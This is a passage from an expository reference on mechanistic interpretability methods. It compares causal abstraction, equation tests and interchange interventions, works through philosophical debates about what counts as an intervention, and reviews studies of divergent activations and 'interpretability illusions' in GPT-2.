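Even within a single method, the verdict can depend on how many variables we change together. In another example from Jenner and colleagues, a network has five identical units, each of which is true if the input is between 5 and 10. The network outputs the majority value. According to the explanation, two of the units check whether the input is at least 5, two check whether it is at most 10, and one checks both. The output is then true if at least four units are true.

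The explanation gives the right output on every input, and it still matches the network after any swap of one unit. In the network, changing one vote out of five never changes the majority, and in the explanation, one change is never enough to move the count across the threshold of four. But the explanation can fail when two units are swapped. For example, suppose the base input is 1 and the two units that supposedly check for "at least 5" are given their values on 18. In the network, all five units are still false because neither 1 nor 18 is in the range, so the output is false. In the explanation, the two replaced units and the two that check for "at most 10" are all true, so the output is true.

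The equation test would have rejected this explanation without any swap. According to the first equation, its unit should be true on the input 18, but the unit is false. Changing the map doesn't help, because the unit has the same activation for 1 and 18, so no map can assign "less than 5" to one and "at least 5" to the other.

Early versions of interchange interventions allowed only single swaps. Jenner and colleagues say that later versions allow several, but experimenters don't always make more than one, and Mueller and colleagues didn't in their benchmark.

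### Which method is closest to the equation test

Local consistency is the most similar test. It checks each equation separately, reading the intermediate variables and comparing each one only with its immediate parents. It also resembles older methods outside interpretability, such as abstract interpretation in program analysis, which replaces exact values with coarser ones and requires each step on the coarse values to be consistent with the step on the exact ones. Geiger and colleagues treat abstract interpretation as a special case of constructive abstraction.

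Local consistency takes the parents' values from ordinary runs, whereas the equation test sets them from outside and lets the rest of the network respond. In the adder with two copies, overwriting one copy with 9 intervenes on a parent of T, and the resulting total of 11.5 makes T = S1 + C false. The explanation therefore fails the equation test, as it fails causal abstraction, but passes local consistency. Local consistency would also reveal the fault if we drew each parent's value from a separate run, including the parent that the explanation leaves out.

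On the network that computes R = |P − Q|, the plain equation test wrongly accepts the explanation, as local consistency does. The explanation gives R no parents, so there is nothing to set when we test R's equation, and R is 0 on both inputs. The equation for the output also holds for any P and R we write in. We find the error only if we set P and then read R, which the explanation doesn't list as an effect of P. The stricter equation test includes this intervention because it also sets other modelled variables, so it rejects the explanation, as causal abstraction does.

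### When the verdicts have to agree

The equation test and causal abstraction always give the same verdict on an acyclic model if the researcher requires exact agreement, admits the same interventions in both tests, and reads every high-level variable. If the whole model passes, it gives the right value for each variable after every admissible intervention, including those that set the variable's parents, so each equation passes as well. The converse is the earlier result that the whole model passes if each equation passes exactly, which also requires the network's own activations to be admissible values. Jenner and colleagues state a matching result, that an explanation is a causal abstraction if local consistency holds exactly and for all possible inputs to each step.

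Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, make a similar comparison using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. They define a mechanism-level abstraction, in which every high-level equation must correspond to a definite piece of the low-level model. That piece may take as input only the low-level variables that realise the equation's parents, and its output, translated into a high-level value, must match the result of applying the equation to the parents' high-level values. They note that any constructive abstraction already implies a very similar condition for each equation. However, a constructive abstraction doesn't guarantee that the separate pieces exist.

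Their main theorem shows exactly when the two tests give different verdicts, assuming that every high-level variable other than the inputs counts as an output and so gets compared. For a deterministic model such as a neural network, a constructive abstraction extends to the mechanism level if and only if every path from one high-level variable's cluster to another's passes through the clusters of the second variable's parents. This condition fails in one of their examples. The high-level variable Y has no parents, but in the low-level model X influences the pair of variables that realise Y. The map discards that influence when it computes Y's value, so the model is a constructive abstraction but not a mechanism-level one.

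The same thing can happen in an adder. Suppose one unit holds A + B + C and another holds C. The map subtracts the second from the first to get S1, and the network computes the total, T, by doing the same subtraction and adding C from a separate connection. S1 = A + B and T = S1 + C both hold for every input and every pair of values we write into the two units. The explanation passes the equation test and causal abstraction, but fails the wiring condition because C feeds into the cluster for S1 without being a parent of S1.

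This doesn't seem to be a mistake in the explanation. If we describe the same two units by their difference and the second unit's value, the difference depends only on A and B, and the forbidden path disappears. So the stricter verdict depends partly on which low-level variables we choose. The wiring condition is also hard to meet in ordinary networks, where every unit in one layer usually connects to every unit in the next. A tiny weight from C to the unit that holds S1 would violate it, even if that weight never changed what the map reads. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often the abstractions people use in practice meet the condition.

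It would, however, settle Jørgensen's puzzle without running the network. If Y1 has X2 as its cluster, the path from the input X1 to X3 bypasses the only parent the explanation gives Y2. Lorenz and Tull's definition rules this out, whichever inputs occur. Someone who thinks the chain is a bad explanation even on (0, 0) and (1, 1) could cite the wiring as the reason.

The agreement requires exactness because small local errors can grow. Jenner and colleagues imagine a network that simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and an explanation that does the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. The local error at each step is small, but a double pendulum is chaotic, so after enough steps the two simulations give unrelated results. The explanation would then fail a test of the final output, even though the sum of its local errors is small.

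### When researchers read only the output

A trained network has shown the opposite disagreement, with poor agreement inside the network and good agreement at the output. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfies all its clauses. Each formula had ten clauses, such as "x0 or not x3", and up to five variables. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

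In their explanation, the first part of the network reads the formula as a list of clauses. Then 34 units each respond to whether the formula is true under particular assignments out of a total of 32. Finally, the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these units is active. They tried two versions of the middle step. In the simpler one, a unit is active if the formula is true under at least one assignment on the unit's list. In the other, a decision tree predicts each unit's state, to account for assignments that make a unit less active.

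Palumbo and colleagues checked the middle step in two ways. First, they ran a local check on ordinary runs: they read the clauses from the network, applied the explanation's next step, and compared the result with the states of the 34 units. Second, they replaced the network's activations with ones built from the explanation's values and measured only how often the answer changed. The table gives their upper estimates of the error.

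| Check | Decision trees | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| States of the 34 units | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Network's answer after the replacement | 1.28% | 0.29% |

The decision trees do clearly better on the local check, but the simpler version does better on the output check, where both do very well. A researcher who used only the output check would have chosen the simpler version, which is wrong about the inside of the network on almost a third of formulas.

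The contrast is smaller than it looks, because a formula counts as an error in the first row if even one of the 34 states is wrong. Such errors can also leave the final answer unchanged, since one active unit is enough for the answer "satisfiable", whether or not others are active. The output check was also easier to pass because of the activation values used. Palumbo and colleagues gave a unit an activation of 2 when it was active according to the explanation, well above the threshold of 0.5 that they used for reading it. Without this higher value, the replacement changed up to 24.9% of answers with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simpler version.

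## Which interventions count as admissible

Both tests require an explanation to hold under every admissible intervention, so anyone free to decide what is admissible can make almost any explanation pass by excluding the interventions under which it fails. In the two-input puzzle, the wrong chain passed until we admitted inputs on which X1 and X2 differ. We need a rule for admitting interventions that doesn't depend on whether the explanation holds under them. James Woodward made the best-known attempt to define an intervention.

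### Woodward's conditions

Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y, and I is whatever sets the value of X. Woodward counts I as an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

1. I causes X.
2. I controls X completely, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
3. If I affects Y, it does so only through X.
4. I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts by a route that avoids X.

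In a drug trial, X might be whether a patient takes the drug, Y whether the patient recovers, and I a coin toss that assigns patients to the drug or to nothing. If some patients ignore the toss and decide for themselves, the trial violates the second condition. If patients on the drug get extra visits from a nurse, it violates the third. If a doctor rigs the toss so that healthier patients get the drug, it violates the fourth.

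The definition of an intervention uses the notion of a cause, so it can't explain causation to someone who lacks the concept. Woodward accepts this but denies that the circularity is vicious, because checking the conditions requires knowing what else causes X and Y, but not whether X causes Y. Michael Baumgartner objects that this leads to a regress, since establishing that I causes X would take an intervention on I, then another on whatever sets I, and so on. In 2013 he and Isabelle Drouet argued that interventionist grounds alone can never justify the claim that something is an intervention.

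Econometrics has the same difficulty. Economists often rely on an instrumental variable, which happens to vary X as an experimenter would. An example is a change in the law that keeps some pupils in school longer. *Causal Instrumental Variables and Interventions* (Reiss, 2005) shows that the technique can lead to false causal conclusions unless we make fairly strong causal assumptions beforehand. These assumptions closely resemble Woodward's conditions, and economists usually leave them unstated.

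Whether an intervention has to be possible also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* discusses two quantities, M and B, where we can calculate M for any imagined "setting" of B, but this doesn't show that B causes M. If we count only possible interventions, we correctly conclude that M causes B, because some of them change B by changing M but not the reverse. This requirement excludes very little in a neural network, since we can overwrite any activation with any number.

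### Omar, Sofia and a prediction that can't fail

Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, who posed the two-input puzzle, formalizes the circularity worry with Luigi Gresele and Sebastian Weichwald in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* They introduce it with a dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, each with a mean of 0. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells Omar to check by setting B to 5, and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

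Omar tries something, but B still varies, so Sofia asks him to try again. This time B is always 5, but A is always 1. Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well. On the third attempt, B is 5 and A keeps its usual distribution. Sofia takes this as proof that she was right.

She couldn't have lost, because she predicted, in effect, that if Omar sets B to 5 and leaves the distribution of A unchanged, then B will be 5 and the distribution of A will be unchanged. That is true even if B causes A.

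Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald distinguish actions, which people carry out in the world, from interventions, which are operations in a model. An interpretation is a rule that specifies which actions count as which interventions. A model is interventionally valid, relative to an interpretation and a set of interventions, if it correctly predicts the result of every action that the interpretation counts as one of those interventions.

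Sofia's interpretation is circular. She counts an action as a particular intervention only if it gives the targeted variables the specified distribution given their parents, leaves every other variable depending on its parents exactly as her model describes, and creates no dependencies that the model's graph excludes. Together these conditions fix the distribution of all the variables, so an action counts exactly when the results match her prediction. Under this interpretation, every model that fits the observational data is interventionally valid, and no experiment can refute such a model.

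### Why reasonable requirements lead back to the circle

Avoiding Sofia's interpretation is harder than it looks. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald list five things that we might want from any interpretation:

- D0: An action that counts as an intervention gives the targeted variables the specified distribution given their parents.
- D1: If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
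- D2: An action doesn't count as two interventions for which the model makes different predictions.
- D3: Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we are considering.
- D4: An action that creates dependencies excluded by the graph doesn't count as an intervention.

Each sounds harmless. Yet any interpretation that satisfies D1 to D4 is Sofia's, at least for actions that change the data at all.

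If an action that changes the data creates an excluded dependency, then by D4 it counts as no intervention, as it would for Sofia. Otherwise, some intervention in the model, which we can call the mimic, reproduces the action's results exactly, though it may have to alter every equation at once. Suppose the interpretation counts the action as an intervention d. By D3 we can ignore every intervention except d and the mimic. By D1 the action also counts as the mimic, and by D2 the model must make the same prediction for both. The mimic's prediction is correct, so d's is too. The action therefore counts only as interventions whose predictions come true, and by D1 it counts as all of them.

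We have to give something up, and one option is to drop D1 and admit only perfect interventions, which make a variable independent of its parents. Hard interventions are the simplest case. Defenders of a model could then no longer explain away a bad result by claiming that the experimenter also subtly changed another variable's equation.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald illustrate this with total cholesterol, an example from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004). Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In a stylised version, LDL and HDL vary independently around 0, and a heart disease score averages 2 × LDL − HDL. In the observational data, the score rises by 0.5 on average for each extra unit of total cholesterol. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease can therefore fit the data perfectly.

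Suppose an action raises average LDL by 1. Average total cholesterol also rises by 1, so the action counts as a perfect intervention on total cholesterol. The model predicts that the score will rise by 0.5, but it rises by 2, so the model is false. Sofia would have replied that the action also changed how heart disease depends on total cholesterol, so it wasn't the intervention she had in mind.

This rule can be too harsh. If an action makes one variable independent of its parents and also changes another variable's equation, the rule may count only the first change. The model's prediction based on that change alone will usually be wrong, even if the model correctly describes the two changes together.

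### How far the result reaches networks

An appendix to *What is causal about causal models and representations?* applies these ideas to causal abstraction and concludes that abstraction doesn't guarantee interventional validity. In one example, the low-level model has a single variable with values from 1 to 4, all equally likely, and the high-level model encodes it as two independent bits. This satisfies one of Beckers and Halpern's definitions of abstraction. Setting the number to 1 makes both bits 0. If we count that as an intervention on the second bit alone, the high-level model wrongly predicts that the first bit will still be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Another example shows that, conversely, a change of variables can turn an invalid model into a valid one without being an abstraction under that definition.

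The second conclusion is that causal abstraction usually leads to a regress. We define an intervention on a high-level variable in terms of interventions on a low-level model. We must then say which actions count as those interventions, which seems to require a model at a still lower level. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald make an exception for neural networks, where the regress stops at the activations because the network is itself a causal model with a known graph. At that level even Sofia's interpretation is harmless, since we know on independent grounds which model is right.

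So it is clear whether an experimenter has set a unit to 9, but people may still disagree about whether doing so also sets S1 to 9. In the adder that averages two copies of A + B, for example, overwriting one copy with 9 didn't give the predicted total. A defender could say that a real intervention on S1 would have changed both copies. This reply sounds like Sofia's, but it may well be right. It is fair if the defender adopts a new alignment map that includes both copies and accepts the results of the next experiment.

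We can be this strict despite the impossibility result. We can decide whether an edit sets S1 to 9 by looking only at the activations we write in, before the rest of the network has run. This rule violates D1, because an edit elsewhere in the network could have exactly the predicted results without counting as an intervention on S1, but that seems a small loss.

The test becomes circular again when its results help to choose the rule for admitting interventions. Distributed alignment search partly selects interventions by their results, as Sofia did, and avoids her mistake only because the finished rotation can still fail on new pairs. Sutter and colleagues' construction relies entirely on such selection, since it picks activations because they lead to the predicted output.

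The difficulty is greater for claims about a language model's behaviour. Developers might try to make a model more honest by training it on human feedback or on a written list of principles. Researchers have no shared understanding of whether both count as the same intervention on honesty, or of what else about the model each may change.

### Four policies for editing activations

We can compare four policies for intervening on a high-level variable in a network. Three limit which activations we may write in, and the fourth requires us to try every realisation of a high-level value.

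The most permissive policy is to admit **any activation value**. It rules out explanations that otherwise look perfect, including the circuit for the binary matching network. No input sets both units that encode B1 to 1. If we set them to (1, 1), which maps to B1 = 1, while the other two inputs are equal, the circuit predicts C = 1. But the network outputs 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02, which maps to C = 0. The circuit is therefore false under this policy, although it is right for all 16 inputs and every swap between them.

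Admitting unusual values can be useful. For example, setting a difference to 3 showed that a network squares numbers instead of taking absolute values. But if every value were admissible, even a flawless adder would fail once the numbers became too large for its number format.

A second policy is to admit only **values that some input produces**, as interchange interventions do. Under this policy, the matching circuit passes the test, and S1 stays between 0 and 18 in an adder for single digits. But the policy restricts only the part we overwrite, so it still allows combinations of values that never occur together in an ordinary run.

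The third policy excludes those combinations too, by admitting only **joint states that some input produces**. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) describes a way to suppress neurons under this restriction, called coherent counterfactual ablation. He changes the input in small steps, each the smallest change that lowers the selected neurons at equal rates, and lets the network recompute everything else. Setting the neurons to zero directly would usually give a state that no input produces. He then tests which other neurons have changed by more than a set margin. The method can get stuck before the selected neurons reach zero, even when some input would silence them. So far, Bleher has tried it only on small networks.

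The ablated state is natural, but moving the input isn't an intervention on a neuron in Woodward's sense, because the neuron still depends on its usual causes and the input affects other neurons by other routes. As a result, in a hand-built network that sorts points into four quadrants, Bleher's method finds links in both directions between the neuron for a quadrant and the two first-layer neurons that detect the signs of the coordinates, although the first layer feeds the quadrant neuron and not the other way round. Bleher describes the method as counterfactual reasoning about which neurons encode a feature together, not as an intervention on a neuron.

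The third policy is too strict for testing equations. S1 equals A + B in every ordinary run of an adder that stores the sum, so we could never set S1 to 9 while A and B are 1 and 3. We could relax the policy to require only that the layer we edit is in a natural state, but then an adder that stores A + B and never uses it would pass. If we run the network on [1, 3, 5] and replace that whole layer with its activations on [4, 5, 5], later layers that receive nothing from elsewhere will give the answer to [4, 5, 5], which we could have learned by running that input.

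The fourth policy requires the right result for **every realisation of the high-level value**. For example, if we raise total cholesterol by 1 entirely through LDL, the average heart disease score rises by 2. If we raise it entirely through HDL, the score falls by 1. If we split the increase evenly, the score rises by 0.5, as the model predicts. Two trials that raised total cholesterol by the same amount could therefore reach opposite conclusions, even if both were run correctly. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. The remedy is to replace total cholesterol with LDL and HDL as separate variables. This would be unnecessary for a disease that depended only on the total.

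The same thing happens in a network if the alignment map adds two activations that have different effects later on. An average score may not reveal this, because errors in different trials can cancel out.

In the binary matching network, B1 = 0 can be realised in two ways, but this ambiguity is harmless because the rest of the network responds the same way to both.

An alternative is to choose a standard realisation for each value. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* considers admitting only the simplest action that achieves an intervention. In its example, a person can go to one of three places on the left or three on the right. Two of the places on the left give a reward of +1, but the nearest one gives −1. The model predicts that going left leads to +1 two thirds of the time. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to choose among the three places at random.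 If the simplest way is to take the shortest walk, the person always gets −1 and the model is wrong. Interchange interventions are like the random choice, because the realisation depends on which source inputs we draw, while writing in one hand-picked vector fixes the realisation, as the shortest walk does.

*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* takes a more flexible view, on which an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and, all things considered, we can use the intervention to identify that effect reliably. The same variable could then be acceptable for one question but not for another.

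The table shows how the four policies judge three explanations, assuming that we try everything each policy admits.

| Explanation and network | Any value | Values some input produces | Joint states some input produces | Every realisation of values the model reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit, for the binary matching network | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects, because the map reads (1, 1) as B1 = 1 |
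| T = S1 + C, for a single-digit adder that treats any S1 above 18 as 18 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| T = S1 + C, for an adder that stores A + B but never uses it | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

We get the most sensible verdicts by combining the second and fourth policies, so that we try every realisation that some input produces and no others. The combined test accepts the matching circuit, rejects the unused sum, and would expose a variable like total cholesterol. It also accepts the adder that stops at 18, so passing the test does not support predictions about larger numbers.

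### States that the network doesn't normally visit

The second policy and the combined one both admit combinations that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions lead to unnatural states and when this matters.

Some divergence from the natural states is almost unavoidable when an intervention combines coordinates from different states. Suppose the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius r, with one state at the right edge and another at the top. Combining the first coordinate of the right-hand state with the second coordinate of the top one gives a point r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes contains all such mixtures.

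Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for three common intervention methods. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation vector, the second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the third is a version of distributed alignment search. They compared altered and natural states using earth mover's distance, which measures how far one cloud of points has to move to turn into another. With every method, the altered states were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states was. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

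A divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change the result. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, replacing 7 with 3 makes no difference, even if 3 never occurs naturally alongside the other activations. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. Adding v leaves Wh unchanged, but it may change the individual products that are summed to give Wh, which matters if the claim is about single weights.

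Other divergences are harmful because they activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in natural states. In their example, four activations feed three ReLU units, and the network outputs class A if the units' values sum to more than 0.

| State | Activations | Three units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
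| Class A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First class B state after the intervention | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B state makes the network classify it as A. This change comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural state activates, so the result doesn't confirm that the network uses this direction to distinguish the classes.

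Grant and colleagues note that the effect disappears if we first move the altered state to the nearest point between the natural class A states. That point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network doesn't assign it to class A. However, the corrected state is also unnatural, because no input produces it.

A harmful intervention can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. The altered state still leads to class A when the context is below 0.75, but leads to class C above it. In natural states, no context below 1 leads to C. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss the problem, and nobody can test every context of a large network.

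Restricting ourselves to values from ordinary runs doesn't prevent false confirmations. In another of their examples, the output is

y = h1 − h2 + h3/2 + h4/2

and only its sign matters. In every natural state h1 equals h2, so these two activations cancel and y depends only on the others. Take the base state (1, 1, 1, 1), where y is 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1), where y is −1. If we swap in only h2, we get (1, 3, 1, 1) and y becomes −1, as in the source. It looks as if h2 carried the decision. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

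To reduce divergence, they change how distributed alignment search learns its map. The training still rewards the predicted output, but it also penalises altered states that are far from the average natural state with the same high-level values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. A second version uses only the penalty and applies it only to the directions that encode the variables. On an artificial task with ten classes, this version reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%.

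The maps from the second version also transferred better to classes left out of training. Across the runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on these classes. This is encouraging, but it comes from a small artificial task, and Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

An unfamiliar state can make a false claim look true, as in the example with the third unit, so defenders of an explanation shouldn't blame such states only when the explanation fails. If we exclude a trial because its state is too far from natural ones, we should set the limit before we see the output and exclude successes beyond it as well as failures, because discarding only the failures would repeat Sofia's method.

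### Fat-handed interventions

Even a perfectly natural edit seems to violate Woodward's conditions. S1's value is whatever the alignment map gives for the units that encode it, so we can't change S1 without changing those units. If we change them enough for the map to give a new value, we have changed S1, with no intermediate step. But the units also affect the output. If we treat S1 and the units as distinct variables, an intervention on S1 therefore affects the output through the units by a route that avoids S1, which violates the third condition.

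Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it changes something besides its target that also affects the outcome, as a thick finger presses two keys at once. The problem came up in the philosophy of neuroscience, where Carl Craver proposed in 2007 that we can recognise the components of a mechanism by mutual manipulability. If we disable certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, the rat gets worse at finding its way through a maze, and if we make the rat navigate a maze, those cells become active. According to Craver, these two results together show that the cells' activity is a component of the rat's navigation.

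Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter replied in 2016 that the second kind of intervention can't meet Woodward's conditions. The rat's navigation consists partly in the activity of its cells, so whatever changes the navigation also changes some of that activity directly. They based their own criterion on this. If every attempt to change a phenomenon also changes some of its parts, however carefully we intervene, the best explanation is that the parts constitute it.

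Woodward revised his account to allow for such cases. When one variable determines another by definition or by constituting it, an intervention may change both together. We don't have to hold the units fixed while we set S1 to 9, because that would be impossible. The conditions still apply to everything else. For example, an edit that changes S1 must not also change C.

Critics replied that the revision deprives us of evidence, because an experiment that changes a whole and its parts at once can't show which of them produced the effect. Someone who says that S1 caused the output and someone who says that only the units did will predict the same result for every edit.

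For the equation test and causal abstraction, this doesn't seem to be a serious loss. Both keep S1 and the units in separate models, so neither has to treat them as competing causes. We still have to choose a realisation for each edit, and every realisation includes details that S1 omits. When we set B1 to 0 by writing in (1, 0), we also make the first input look larger than the second. If every realisation leads to the same result, the edit is as good as a precise intervention on B1. If the results differ, as they do for total cholesterol, the edit is fat-handed in a way that Woodward's revision doesn't allow, because the value of the high-level variable doesn't determine the effect.

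## Whether a passed test shows that the network uses the variable

An intervention can change a network's output exactly as an explanation predicts even though the network normally reaches its answer by another route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units and outputs y:

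h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 2 × h2 + h3

The output always equals x. The first unit has no connection to the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second is dormant, because it could change the output but is 0 on every input. Only h3 carries x to the output.

Suppose someone claims that the network stores x along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The coordinate along this direction is V = (h1 + h2)/√2, which equals x/√2 on every ordinary run, so V contains information about x. To test the claim, we replace V in a run on x = 0 with its value from a run on x = 1, leaving everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. This adds 0.5 to both h1 and h2. The hidden state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the output is 1, as it would be if the network stored x along this direction.

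The same thing happens for any pair of inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, although the swap doesn't change h3. The two runs differ in V only because they differ in h1. The direction contains equal parts of h1 and h2, so the swap writes half of that difference into the dormant unit, and the weight of 2 doubles it back to the full difference. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

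### The equation test on the toy network

The analysis in this subsection is this reference's own. The claim about V comes to two equations:

V = x/√2

y = √2 × V

The first equation holds on every input. To test the second, we run the network on x = 0 and set V to 1/√2, for which the equation predicts y = 1. Several hidden states realise this value of V.

| Hidden state | How we get it | Predicted y | Actual y |
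|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | The swap | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | Changing only h1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | Changing only h2 | 1 | 2 |

The claim passes the test if only the swap is admissible, but fails if every realisation is admissible. It also fails if we treat h1 and h2 as the cluster for V and admit only realisations that some input produces. The input x = 1 sets these units to (1, 0), and writing those values into the run on x = 0 leaves the output at 0.

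The true account is that h3 = x and y = h3. Setting h3 to 1 in the run on x = 0 gives the state (0, 0, 1) and the output 1, so this account passes. It also passes for every other value of h3, as long as h2 keeps its natural value of 0.

This looks like a clear win for the equation test, but it depends on treating the three units as the basic variables. Makelov and colleagues show in an appendix that we can describe the same hidden layer by three other perpendicular directions, one of which is V's. The other two coordinates are

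D = (h2 + h3 − h1)/√3

E = (h2 − h1 − 2 × h3)/√6

and the output is √2 × V + √3 × D. D is 0 on every input, so it is now the dormant coordinate, and E is disconnected. V has taken over the role of h3.

In this description, h3 mixes a dormant and a disconnected coordinate. If we treat D and E as its cluster and write their values on x = 1 into the run on x = 0, the hidden state becomes (0.5, −0.5, 1). Here h3 is 1, but the output is 0. The true account now fails for the same reason the claim about V did earlier.

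If we run the network on x = 1 and hold V at 0, we get the same state, and so the same output of 0. Blocking V therefore stops the input from reaching the output. V, like h3, would pass both a check that changing it is enough to change the output and a check that blocking it prevents the change.

### A direction in GPT-2 that seems to carry a name's position

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the benchmark's name-completion task, in which the right answer is whichever of two names the sentence doesn't repeat. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found that some attention heads (parts that move information between words) in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name.

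The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which each part of the model adds its output. Layer 8 also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which Wang and colleagues had found contributes little to the task. The MLP expands its input to 3,072 hidden activations and then compresses them to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations are therefore disconnected, meaning that they have no effect on the output.

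The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the name's position in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped the activations along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table gives the average drop in the model's preference for the right name. A drop of 0% means the swap had no effect, and a drop above 100% means the model on average prefers the wrong name.

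| What the researchers swapped | Drop in preference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

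Swapping one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than swapping all of its activations, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. (No direction there is disconnected from everything later, so the researchers removed the part that the three main name-copying heads can't read.)

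Overfitting doesn't explain the result, since the test sentences used new names, places, objects and templates. Restricting the search to a single direction doesn't explain it either, because the effect also appeared with 100 dimensions. Most tellingly, when the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger.

They argue that such directions should be common. Suppose one part of a model passes a feature to a later part through the residual stream, and an MLP lies between them. The MLP receives the feature as input, so its hidden activations will usually differ with the feature's value. Its output matrix can write in almost any direction, including the one that the later part reads. A search can therefore find a single direction in the hidden activations that both correlates with the feature and affects the later part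 when changed, whatever the MLP normally does.

The result could also mean that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the name's position but cancel each other out, and that the swap separates them by changing only one. Makelov and colleagues say they can't rule this out, partly because there is no settled definition of the true explanation. They think strong features are unlikely to cancel so exactly. It would also be surprising if every MLP on such a path took part in the task, since most tasks seem to need few components.

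Makelov and colleagues also found the effect in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, changing one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". Removing the direction's disconnected part destroyed the effect, and swapping the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. This may explain why researchers had been able to change a fact by editing layers that didn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that a common kind of edit is approximately equivalent to changing a single direction, so an edit could work by activating a dormant pathway. Such an edit may still achieve its aim of changing the model, but its success is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

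### Is it an illusion?

The group behind distributed alignment search rejected the label. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent things. (Geiger is also listed as an author of the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper that appeared at a conference in 2024, so the two camps overlap.)

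Wu and colleagues' main argument is a calculation on the toy network. Makelov and colleagues' diagnostic removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the swap still works. Wu and colleagues apply it to h3, the unit that really carries x. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into the disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and the remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). When the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5, swapping h3 gives an output of 5. Swapping only the remainder gives 1.8, or 20% of the change, so by this standard the true direction is also an illusion.

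The 20% figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and none of the effect is lost. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes it.) V also keeps its whole effect with rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40%, twice as much as h3. The diagnostic fails to single out V either way, because the output is one number and only one direction in the hidden layer affects it. The diagnostic can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

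Wu and colleagues argue more generally that a direction that follows the natural variation will usually have a disconnected part. The states that inputs produce occupy only part of the activation space, and nothing requires that part to be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. This seems right, so a disconnected part isn't enough reason to reject a direction. However, the argument doesn't account for the MLP with random weights.

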